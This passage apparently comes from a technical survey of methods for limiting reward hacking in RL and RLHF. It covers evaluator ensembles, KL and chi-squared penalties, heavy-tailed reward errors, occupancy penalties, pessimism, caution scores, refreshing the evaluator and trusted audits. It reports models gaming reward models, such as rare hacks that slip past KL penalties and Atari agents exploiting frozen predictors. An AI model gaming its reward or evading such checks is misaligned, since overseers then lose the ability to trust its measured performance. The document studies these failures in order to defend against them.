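The rules for combining scores can now apply to these differences. The mean rule admits the transition if the average of the d_i is at least 0, and the worst-case rule admits it only if every d_i is. The variance penalty requires

mean of d_i − λ × variance of d_i ≥ 0.

Taking differences first can reverse the decision. In this example, three evaluators score a copy of the agent trained with transition X, a copy trained with transition Y, and a copy trained with neither.

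| Copy of the learner | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the transition | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5.67 |
| With X | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 5.40 |
| With Y | 6 | 8.5 | 8 | 6.92 |

Penalising each copy's scores separately would reject X, although all three evaluators rate it an improvement, and would admit Y, although the third evaluator rates it a loss of 1. The paired rule admits X because its differences of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 have a mean of 0.67, which leaves 0.53 after a penalty of 0.14. It rejects Y because its differences of 1, 1.5 and −1 have a mean of 0.50, which falls to −0.08 after a penalty of 0.58.

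The evaluators' original scores of 5, 7 and 9 differ mostly because the evaluators disagree about how well the task is going overall, which doesn't affect the choice between the copies. Subtraction removes that disagreement. Afrin and Shihab compare two responses to the same prompt for a similar reason, since any constant a judge adds for that prompt cancels.

Increasing K adds a moderate amount of computation, because a test needs no more training updates or rollout steps. Five evaluators would need five predictions for each rollout step, and all of them, including their value functions, would need further training between tests. A single shared value function would take less computation, but its errors would affect every evaluator and wouldn't be visible in the spread.

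The spread of the d_i also leaves out the noise in the rollouts, because all the evaluators score the same runs. If a lucky start makes the copy trained with the transition look better, all the d_i rise together. This noise has to be estimated separately, from the variation between rollouts.

Requiring agreement could also block useful learning. If a harmless transition has no true effect on the score, and each evaluator's d_i is equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative, one evaluator would admit the transition half the time. Five independent evaluators would all admit it only 1 time in 32. A practical rule would therefore need a small tolerance below zero, but every increase in that tolerance would let slightly harmful transitions through.

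The paired rule looks most promising for one of MCVL's known failures, the variant of Absent Supervisor with ten supervisors. Evaluators with different random starting weights would probably give different scores to such unfamiliar inputs, so the test could reject the transition. The rule wouldn't help with CoastRunners, where every evaluator trained on normal laps would score circling higher.

All the evaluators would also learn from the same replay buffer. If one hacking transition passed the test, they would all start to learn its bonus and come to share an error that one of them might otherwise have caught. Training them on different parts of the buffer would slow this down but leave each with less data.

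## Conservative objectives

If every evaluator in an ensemble makes the same mistake, no way of combining their scores will remove it. Developers can still limit how far the agent exploits the mistake by changing the objective it maximises. One family of conservative objectives penalises the policy for moving away from a trusted policy. The other, which includes an ensemble's variance penalty, lowers the predicted reward where the prediction is uncertain and lets the policy move freely where the data are good.

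### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual objective for training a language model is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't change the total, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every response a. Solving for π gives the formula that accounted for the rise in wrong-drawer failures,

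π(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy.

The exponential makes this policy very sensitive to high scores. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain hack once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it 10 points above everything else. The hack's share of responses rises to 2% with β = 1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.5. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so making a one-in-a-million response certain adds just 13.8. At β = 0.5, the resulting penalty is 6.9, which is less than the 10 points gained.

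### Heavy-tailed errors

A smaller β would also have failed, but a larger one would have kept the hack rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a case in which no β is large enough. They write the learned reward as the intended reward plus an error. In this case the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

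The learned reward is then heavy-tailed as well, and a policy can raise its average as far as it likes at almost no KL cost. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a desired gain c.
2. Raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down all the others slightly.
3. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now scores above t.
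4. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) × log(1/the original probability of exceeding t). If the tail is heavy, this shrinks to 0 as t grows.

The table shows what a gain of at least 10 requires under two reward distributions. The reference policy scores above x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^−x in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
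|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference in all but one response in 100,000. The average learned reward still rises by 10 or more, while the average intended reward stays about the same if it is light-tailed. The closed-form solution also does not apply when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite for every β and no policy maximizes the objective.

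The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the intended reward might grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target. An agent at the target can still raise its reward by making rare hacks more extreme, and can offset the extra KL by giving up quality in its ordinary behavior.

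Bounding the reward prevents this failure but can cause another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developers clip very large profits and losses. Beyond the clipping limits, the size of a profit or loss no longer affects the agent's reward.

One study tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret for the larger model. The study also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence, because the sequence is so improbable, but less than 0.03 to the average reward. A stronger search might find a worse case, since there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

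Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Over-optimisation curves, in which the true reward falls, contradict that prediction. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but noisy about ordinary ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but if the noise is large enough, the highest scores go to ordinary responses with large positive errors, and stricter selection stops improving quality.

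### Low divergence in a legal-reasoning model

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy fell while the KL divergence was below 0.01. The reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned model. It counted case citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and didn't measure whether the answer was right. The formula capped each count at three standard deviations from its starting average, so the total could never exceed 6. A capped reward can't have a heavy upper tail, so this case isn't an example of the heavy-tailed failure, though it resembles one.

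Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a KL coefficient of 0.02. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% (chance) to 7%. Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The instructions told the model to answer at the end, but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the formula rewarded length well beyond that. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or it may have reached the token limit before answering. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing it with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

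The KL figures cover only the first tenth of training.

| Training step, out of 476 | KL divergence | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | 33% |

In a single run, the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 while KL divergence was below 0.01. The collapse to 7% came later, and Sahoo and Shenk give no KL divergence for it. Training software often reports KL divergence per token. If these figures are per token, 0.0073 amounts to about 1.1 over a 150-token response, which is not negligible.

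The experiment shows that a model can behave badly even when the KL divergence is close to zero. A small change to the model is enough to make its answers longer, and here the longer answers did harm.

### A chi-squared penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose a stronger penalty based on chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself. A response that has become a million times more likely therefore contributes 13.8 to the average of the logarithm and a million to the average of the ratio. (This is not the group that developed DVPO.)

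Their method uses both penalties. With rewards between 0 and R, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to about e^(R/β) times more likely. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. The difference is very large for the hack that began as one response in a million and scores 10 points above the rest.

| β | Hack's share with KL only | Hack's share with both penalties |
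|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

The limit applies equally to good responses. If the reference policy writes an excellent proof once in a million attempts, the trained policy will hardly ever write it either.

Chi-squared divergence has a closer connection than KL divergence to how well a reward model works on a new policy. Suppose the engineers trained the reward model on the reference policy's responses, where its typical (root-mean-square) error is e. The new policy's average error is the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref) × error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

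√C × e,

where C is the new policy's average of π/π_ref. Offline reinforcement learning calls C a coverage coefficient, and it equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence as Huang and colleagues define it. With e = 0.1 and C = 4, the average error is at most 0.2. If the policy gives the one-in-a-million response half the time, C is about 250,000 and the limit is 50, which is useless. The KL divergence of that policy is only about 6.

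Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the closed-form solution. If the policy is optimal, the reward for a response must be β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, so DPO can fit the policy to the preferences directly. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in this formula with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and adds some clipping.

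χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. With n preference pairs, its shortfall relative to a given policy is roughly proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's own coverage coefficient. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. The constant in χPO's guarantee grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that are unknown in advance.

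The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences follow the intended reward, apart from random noise. It therefore protects against errors caused by having too few comparisons, but if raters consistently prefer longer summaries for no good reason, χPO will learn that preference too.

### Penalising where the policy goes

A language model usually completes its task in one response, but an agent that moves through an environment can change its behaviour drastically with one unusual action. Suppose a robot reaches a junction and then works for 1,000 steps in whichever corridor it enters. The reference policy turns left 1% of the time. A new policy always turns left and otherwise acts the same. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is 4.6 at the junction and 0 everywhere else, which averages about 0.005 per step. Yet the robot now does all its work in the left corridor, where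 the reference policy did only 1% of its work.

This is why *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) penalises changes in the occupancy measure. The KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures is the average divergence between their action probabilities plus the divergence between their distributions of visited states. A penalty on action probabilities leaves out the second term. For the robot, the divergence between the occupancy measures is 4.6.

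Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty on occupancy measures as well. Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence, and their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

J_obs(π) − λ √(χ²(μ_π, μ_ref)),

where μ_π and μ_ref are the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1. The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²). Here σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between the observed and intended rewards under that policy. A perfect correlation needs no penalty, and a weak one needs a strong penalty.

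Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In all the reward-hacking environments they tried, occupancy penalties led to higher intended reward than penalties on action probabilities. In some environments, the researchers struggled to find a strength for the action penalty that prevented hacking and still let the policy improve on the reference.

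### Whether any penalty strength would work

Occupancy penalties can face the same dilemma. Opryshko and colleagues argue that a penalty strong enough to stop a hack may also stop legitimate learning. They tested this on the four grid worlds they had used for MCVL, without training any agents with the penalty. They used the frozen policy, which stopped learning after pretraining, as the reference and checked whether any λ would make the penalised objective rank the oracle above both the frozen policy and a hacking policy trained on the observed reward.

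Write J_F, J_H and J_O for the observed returns of the frozen, hacking and oracle policies, and D_H and D_O for the divergence of the hacking and oracle policies from the frozen one. The frozen policy's divergence from itself is 0. The oracle scores higher than the frozen policy if J_O − λD_O > J_F, which means

λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O.

The oracle scores higher than the hacking policy if J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H. Rearranging gives λ(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O, and the result depends on which policy has moved further:

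- If D_H is greater than D_O, then λ must exceed (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O).
- If D_H is less than D_O, then λ must be below that ratio. When the hack earns more observed reward than the oracle, the ratio is negative and no positive λ works.
- If the two are equal, λ has no effect on this comparison, and the oracle must already earn more observed reward.

For example, suppose the observed returns are 2 for the frozen policy, 10 for the oracle and 30 for the hacking policy, and D_O is 4. The oracle beats the frozen policy only when λ is below 2. If D_H is 20, it beats the hacking policy when λ is above 1.25, so any λ between 1.25 and 2 works. If D_H is only 6, λ would have to exceed 10, so no λ works.

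Opryshko and colleagues repeated this for 10 random seeds, using 1,000 rollouts to estimate each policy's return and occupancy measure. The divergences require policies with some randomness, so they used softmax policies, which choose higher-valued actions more often, and ε-greedy policies, which choose a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise. The table gives the share of seeds for which some λ ranked the oracle above both other policies.

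| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No seed had a suitable λ in nine of the 16 combinations. Where several seeds had one, the same value may not have worked for all of them. MCVL performed about as well as the oracle on all four tasks.

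The comparison favours MCVL in some ways. Its developers chose both the tasks and the reference policy. A reference closer to the oracle than this pretrained policy would make D_O smaller and a suitable λ easier to find. Updating the reference during training might have a similar effect. The test also counts only a preference for the oracle as success. In the example with D_H = 6, a penalised agent might have settled on a fourth policy that improved on the frozen policy without hacking, and this would still have counted as a failure.

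The results also depend a lot on how the researchers made the policies random. Absent Supervisor goes from 100% to 40 or 50%, and Box Moving from 0% to 40 or 60%, although the underlying value functions are the same. The test shows that the dilemma occurs with these policies, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

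A distance penalty applies to every departure from the reference, even where the reward is well known. The second family of methods is meant to penalize mainly the departures where the reward is uncertain. Much of its theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. The standard approach there is pessimism, which means ranking actions by a lower confidence bound, the estimated value minus an allowance for uncertainty.

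Suppose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The data contain 1,000 tries of action A, with an average reward of 1.0, and 4 tries of action B, with an average of 1.5. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.94 for A and 0.5 for B, so a pessimistic agent picks A.

Picking the policy with the highest lower bound limits how much the agent can lose, provided that no lower bound is above the true value. The chosen policy's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any other policy. The agent therefore loses at most w compared with any other policy, where w is the gap between that other policy's true value and its lower bound. Good data on one good policy are enough, even if the estimates for bad policies are very uncertain. An agent that maximises its estimates instead needs them to be accurate for every policy it might choose. The coverage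 guarantee for χPO has the same form, and Huang and colleagues present their penalty as a practical way to be pessimistic without measuring uncertainty directly.

Conservative Q-Learning (Kumar et al., 2020) applies pessimism to a value function. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha et al., 2026) summarises the method as penalising high Q-values for actions that the data don't support. Such actions are dangerous because many algorithms bootstrap from the next action with the highest estimated value, which the network may have overestimated, and an offline agent can't try the action to discover the error.

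This kind of pessimism helps when data is scarce, but not when it is wrong. If the dataset includes 1,000 presses of Reacher's hidden button, the lower bound for pressing it will be close to the full bonus of 50.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the possibility that the observed reward is wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng assume only that the observed and intended rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Their agent chooses the policy with the best result under the worst intended reward that fits this assumption:

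maximise over π the minimum over R of J_R(π).

Here R ranges over all reward functions with correlation r. This is a max-min problem, and the inner minimum has a formula.

Scale the observed reward so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and call it P. Scale the intended reward in the same way. One can then write it as

r × P + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is the part of the intended reward that the observed reward doesn't capture. Under the reference policy, E has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with P. Let p be the new policy's average of P. The first term contributes r × p, which the agent can estimate. E could be almost anything, so the adversary makes it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference.

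How low it can get depends on how different the occupancy measures are. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the new policy's average of E at −√χ² at worst. The adversary can't quite reach this, because E has to stay uncorrelated with P, and the limit becomes −√(χ² − p²). In the worst case, then, the new policy's advantage over the reference is

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

Suppose r is 0.5 and two policies both have p = 2. If χ² is 5 for the first policy, its advantage is at least 1 − 0.87 × 1 = 0.13 standard deviations of the intended reward. If χ² is 20 for the second, its advantage in the worst case is 1 − 0.87 × 4 = −2.5. The two policies are equally good by the observed reward, but only the first is certain to be an improvement.

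The formula turns uncertainty about the reward into a penalty on distance. It resembles ORPO's objective, so the two families overlap here. Unlike ORPO, the max-min version doesn't count the part of the policy's movement that shows up as observed reward. The weight of its penalty relative to the reward term is √(1 − r²)/r, which grows without limit as the correlation r approaches 0, whereas ORPO's never exceeds σ.

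The max-min policies were optimised for worst-case return, and in five environments their worst-case returns were better than those of ORPO's policies. More informatively, they also had higher average returns that varied less over a wide range of correlations. Liu, Sun and Zheng developed a second version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or distance. The worst-case weights show which features a policy is most vulnerable to.

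Someone has to choose r, because measuring it would require the intended reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover states that the reference policy never visits. A correlation under that policy doesn't limit the reward in those states, so the worst case is unbounded. The method therefore can't distinguish a new shortcut from a new hack if both occur in such states.

### A caution score for best-of-n

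Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty separately for each response, and need only one reward model. Their method borrows from exploration research, where agents get a bonus for visiting states in which a small network makes large prediction errors, since large errors suggest that the state is new. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty:

1. Take the reward model's internal representation of a response at some layer.
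2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce this representation on ordinary responses from the language model.
3. When scoring a new response, subtract λ times the predictor's squared error from the reward.
4. Choose the response with the highest adjusted score.

The predictor needs prompts but no human labels. Scoring takes two extra network passes, which can run in parallel with the reward model.

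Yu and colleagues tested this on reasoning problems with known answers. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and generated up to 512 responses per problem with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best-performing number of responses and at 512.

| Problems | Reward model only | Reward minus caution | Caution only |
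|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced over-optimisation. With the reward model alone, accuracy fell by almost 8 points on GSM8K and nearly to zero on BigBench-Hard as the number of responses grew. Subtracting the caution score limited the losses to 1.5 points on GSM8K and 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

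The last column shows that ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The reward model therefore hurt accuracy on those problems, and the gains came from relying on it less. On GSM8K, the reward model did help. The best balance gave the caution score most of the weight and reached 81.0% accuracy at 512 responses, compared with 79.8% for caution alone in the same set of runs.

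What the predictor had to reproduce also mattered. When Yu and colleagues used a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation, as exploration methods often do, accuracy at 512 responses never exceeded 74.9%. Predicting the reward model's own features seems to be a better way to detect the kind of oddness that misleads it.

Caution works against unusual hacks. The robot in Luo and colleagues' experiments opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before any training, so a predictor trained on those attempts would not have flagged the mistake as unusual. Yu and colleagues used the penalty only to choose among responses from a fixed model. Training a policy against it would reward the policy for finding wrong responses that score highly and are easy to predict.

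### Whether more conservatism is safer

Sahoo and colleagues claim to have found that a more conservative start makes later training less safe, even though it should keep the policy close to responses the reward model was trained on.

One experiment trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO on general preference data, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference model. The experiment then trained each copy further on GSM8K problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked how often each copy's answers were correct.

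To measure hacking, they divided the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled score. They summed this gap over training, counting only positive values. The totals were 31, 43 and 146, so by this measure the most conservative start led to the most hacking.

Their explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, the reward models disagree more about these responses, and further training then exploits the disagreement. This happens because a policy that maximises the average score gains from any response that some of the models overrate.

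The experiment is too weak to support the claim. Sahoo and colleagues tested three values of β and report no repeated runs. Three totals come out in increasing order one time in six by chance, so the p-value below 0.05 in the paper can't be right. The strength of the KL penalty during the further training also rose with β, so either could have caused the result.

The measure of hacking is also unstable. It divides by the starting score, which produces huge numbers when that score is near zero, and in the run with the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million. The gap was generally negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that the reward-model score was doing worse than accuracy relative to the start. The totals include only the moments when the gap was positive.

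The proposed mechanism also fits the data poorly. The policies' word choices were about equally varied in all three copies, with entropy between 0.81 and 0.82. The high-β policy's entropy rose slightly during further training, whereas the proposed mechanism predicts a collapse. Its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the other copies' responses were, as the ordinary view predicts. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, with an average spread of 2.09 compared with 1.80, but nothing in the experiment shows that this caused the hacking.

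The theory also suggests the opposite, that a higher β should usually give more variety. In the closed-form solution, a high β flattens e^(r/β) and leaves the policy near its reference, while a low β concentrates the policy on a few high-scoring responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* states in its main text that entropy falls as β rises, but concludes in its appendix proof that entropy rises.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few β values and only one family of models. Testing the idea properly would require varying β only in the first stage, keeping the later penalty fixed, repeating each run several times and comparing the models' accuracy directly.

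## When to refresh the evaluator

A conservative objective slows the policy's movement away from the reward model's training data, but a policy that keeps improving will eventually move beyond it. If developers keep the evaluator fixed, its training data covers less and less of the policy's behaviour. If they retrain it on the policy's recent behaviour, any exploits the policy has learned can influence the new evaluator. MCVL retrains its evaluator at every training step, while DVPO never does.

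### Why MCVL's guarantee covers only one decision

If MCVL accepts a transition, learning from it lowers the intended return by at most 2ε compared with training without it, where ε bounds the evaluator's error. Both policies are forecasts that MCVL uses only for the test. The guarantees for two successive transitions can be chained only if the policy trained without the second is at least as good as the policy trained with the first. Nothing ensures this, because the second test starts from newer networks and a different buffer, and forecasts training up to a later point.

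Even if the forecasts matched, the permitted losses would accumulate. At the earlier limit of 0.84 per decision, 48 such losses would cover the whole range of possible returns.

The evaluator is also trained on the examples it has admitted, so ε can grow. Suppose a hack scores 1 below the alternative when the reward model predicts no bonus for it, and each admitted example raises the predicted bonus enough to add 0.4 to the hack's score. If noise lets three examples through, the hack scores 0.2 above the alternative, and the test admits it even without noise. Opryshko and colleagues describe the favourable version of this loop, in which filtering keeps the buffer clean, which keeps the evaluator accurate. They also warn that a badly calibrated initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

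The reward model also learns to predict bonuses below the testing threshold, which can let larger ones through. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the environment gives a spurious bonus of 0.04 for slightly wrong behaviour and 0.08 for a worse version. Once the model predicts the smaller bonus, the larger one exceeds the prediction by only 0.04, so it enters the buffer untested too. A reward model frozen from the start would have triggered a test at 0.08. The robot experiments couldn't reveal this problem because their bonuses are far above the threshold. In Ant, for example, the bonus is at least 4,000 and the threshold is 2.

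Developers could avoid the moving baseline by keeping the starting evaluator and using it to compare the current policy with the starting policy. If its error on each policy is at most ε, a single comparison limits the total loss to 2ε. But the current policy may behave unlike anything in the old evaluator's data, and then ε is large and the limit is useless.

### What happened without a refresh

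Early evidence for refreshing the evaluator comes from Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward predictor on people's comparisons of short clips of play. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, some agents behaved oddly. In Pong, for example, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from unskilled play, so the predictor had captured only part of the true reward.

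In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models at the end of training and trained new agents on them from scratch. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept moving towards a key without picking it up, and the one in Hero kept shooting at a spider and just missing. The predicted reward rose without a matching rise in the game score. The reward models had been trained on data from a whole run, so including data from late in the run wasn't enough to prevent these exploits. A plausible explanation is that the original labels had corrected only the exploits that the original agent found, and a new agent could find others.

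A frozen reward model doesn't always fail, though, as the permanently frozen baseline showed in five of MCVL's seven tasks.

### Repeated rounds of preference training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what repeated refreshes achieve. In each of four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response.
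3. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices.
4. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

After one round, the policy over-optimised so badly that its gold reward fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. When the researchers restarted the policy from the same point each round, fourth-round policies still had positive gold rewards at that distance. Each round brought a smaller gain than the one before, and for most methods the gains levelled off after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds.

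Reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though they had no more data than the first-round model, so the improvement didn't come only from having more labels. Those comparisons covered the policy's recent behavior. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

Keeping old reward models was less useful than keeping old labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of models from all rounds was no better than using the newest model. With 160 million parameters, ensembles of old and new models did almost as well as pooling the labels.

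Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest scores. The learned and gold score distributions first moved closer together during policy training, then separated again at high KL divergence. This happened in every round and was fastest in the first.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs is guaranteed to bring it to a stable point, where retraining no longer changes it, if the reward model's training problem is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause small enough changes in the policy's outputs. For example, if each round halves the reward model's distance from the stable point, an initial distance of 1 falls to about 0.06 after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks the condition on outputs, since a small change in the reward model can produce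 a very different policy.

A stable reward model may still be a bad one. If raters approve of a flaw, retraining the model on their approval won't correct the flaw. This is one way to produce the shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues warn about in their survey. Wolf and colleagues couldn't observe this in their experiment because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final measure, so the labels in every refresh were correct by the standard of the test.

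### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also refresh the reference policy in the KL penalty. This gives the policy more room to improve, but it weakens the penalty even if β stays the same. Suppose the reward model doesn't change and each round reaches the best policy under the penalty. The first round gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ × e^(r/β).

If π₁ then becomes the reference, the second round gives

π₂ ∝ π₁ × e^(r/β) ∝ π₀ × e^(2r/β).

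Two rounds at β therefore produce the same policy as one round at β/2. With β = 1, the one-in-a-million hack that scored 10 points above everything else rises to a 2% share after the first round and 99.8% after the second.

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round, using the starting policy as the KL reference as well:

- When they returned to the original policy each time, training was the most robust, but each round had to relearn earlier improvements.
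- When they continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.
- When they averaged the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies, results improved steadily, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

The larger reward model helped the averaging method considerably. Wolf and colleagues suspect that averaging might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they stopped at four. A developer who moves the reference to the latest policy needs some evidence that this policy hasn't learned a hack, because the penalty will then keep later policies close to it.

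### Reward models that follow the policy

Collecting new human labels for every update would be impractical. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model continually without new human labels. (This is a different group from the developers of DVPO and χPO.) The reward model receives the text of each response and the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing that text. As training proceeds, these states get more weight in the score.

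After each policy update, R2M also trains the small part of the reward model that turns the hidden states into a score, while the main network stays frozen. It trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating the highest-scoring one as preferred. A second training term spreads the scores within each group of responses further apart, because a policy's responses become more alike as training goes on.

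Adding R2M to a standard training method raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3 points on a summarisation task. Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. The hidden states may therefore carry useful information missing from the text-based score.

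R2M takes its new training labels from the reward model itself. Suppose the reward model scores a padded answer 2 points and a better, shorter answer 1 point. If these are the highest and lowest scores in the group, R2M labels the padded answer as preferred and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. The update adapts the reward model to the policy's current responses but adds no outside evidence about which ones are good. The reward model also takes the policy's hidden states as input, so a change in those states could raise the policy's score without improving its answers.

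In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) refresh a different kind of evaluator, a critic that reads a failed attempt and writes advice. They argue that a frozen critic's advice becomes irrelevant or redundant as the solver improves, so they train the two together. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the solver's next attempt passes the task's own check. Unlike R2M's self-made labels, this check gives the critic outside correction, though any loophole in it would mislead both the critic and the solver. On tasks such as web shopping and question answering, the method beat an earlier critique-based method by only about one percentage point on average. The two methods differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the critic.

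### Audits by a trusted reward

Another option is to leave the reward model frozen and check some of its scores against a trusted source. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, using two larger reward models together as the trusted source. Without these checks, 41% of the policy's gain in learned reward had no matching gain in trusted reward by the end of training.

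During training, the researchers audited each response with probability p. An unaudited response received the learned reward. An audited one received

trusted reward − F × (excess above a tolerance),

where the excess is the learned reward minus the trusted reward, and F sets the size of the fine. The researchers set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting policy's responses fell below it. They kept p × F at 1, so a policy that cared only about its average reward would face the same expected fine for a given response in each version with random fines. Two language models then judged the final policy's responses against the starting policy's.

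| Responses audited | Fine F | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | About 71% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training noise, because with F = 50 a few heavily fined responses dominate an update. The fines themselves also mattered, since at the 5% rate, replacing the learned reward with the trusted one without a fine produced only about a third of the improvement.

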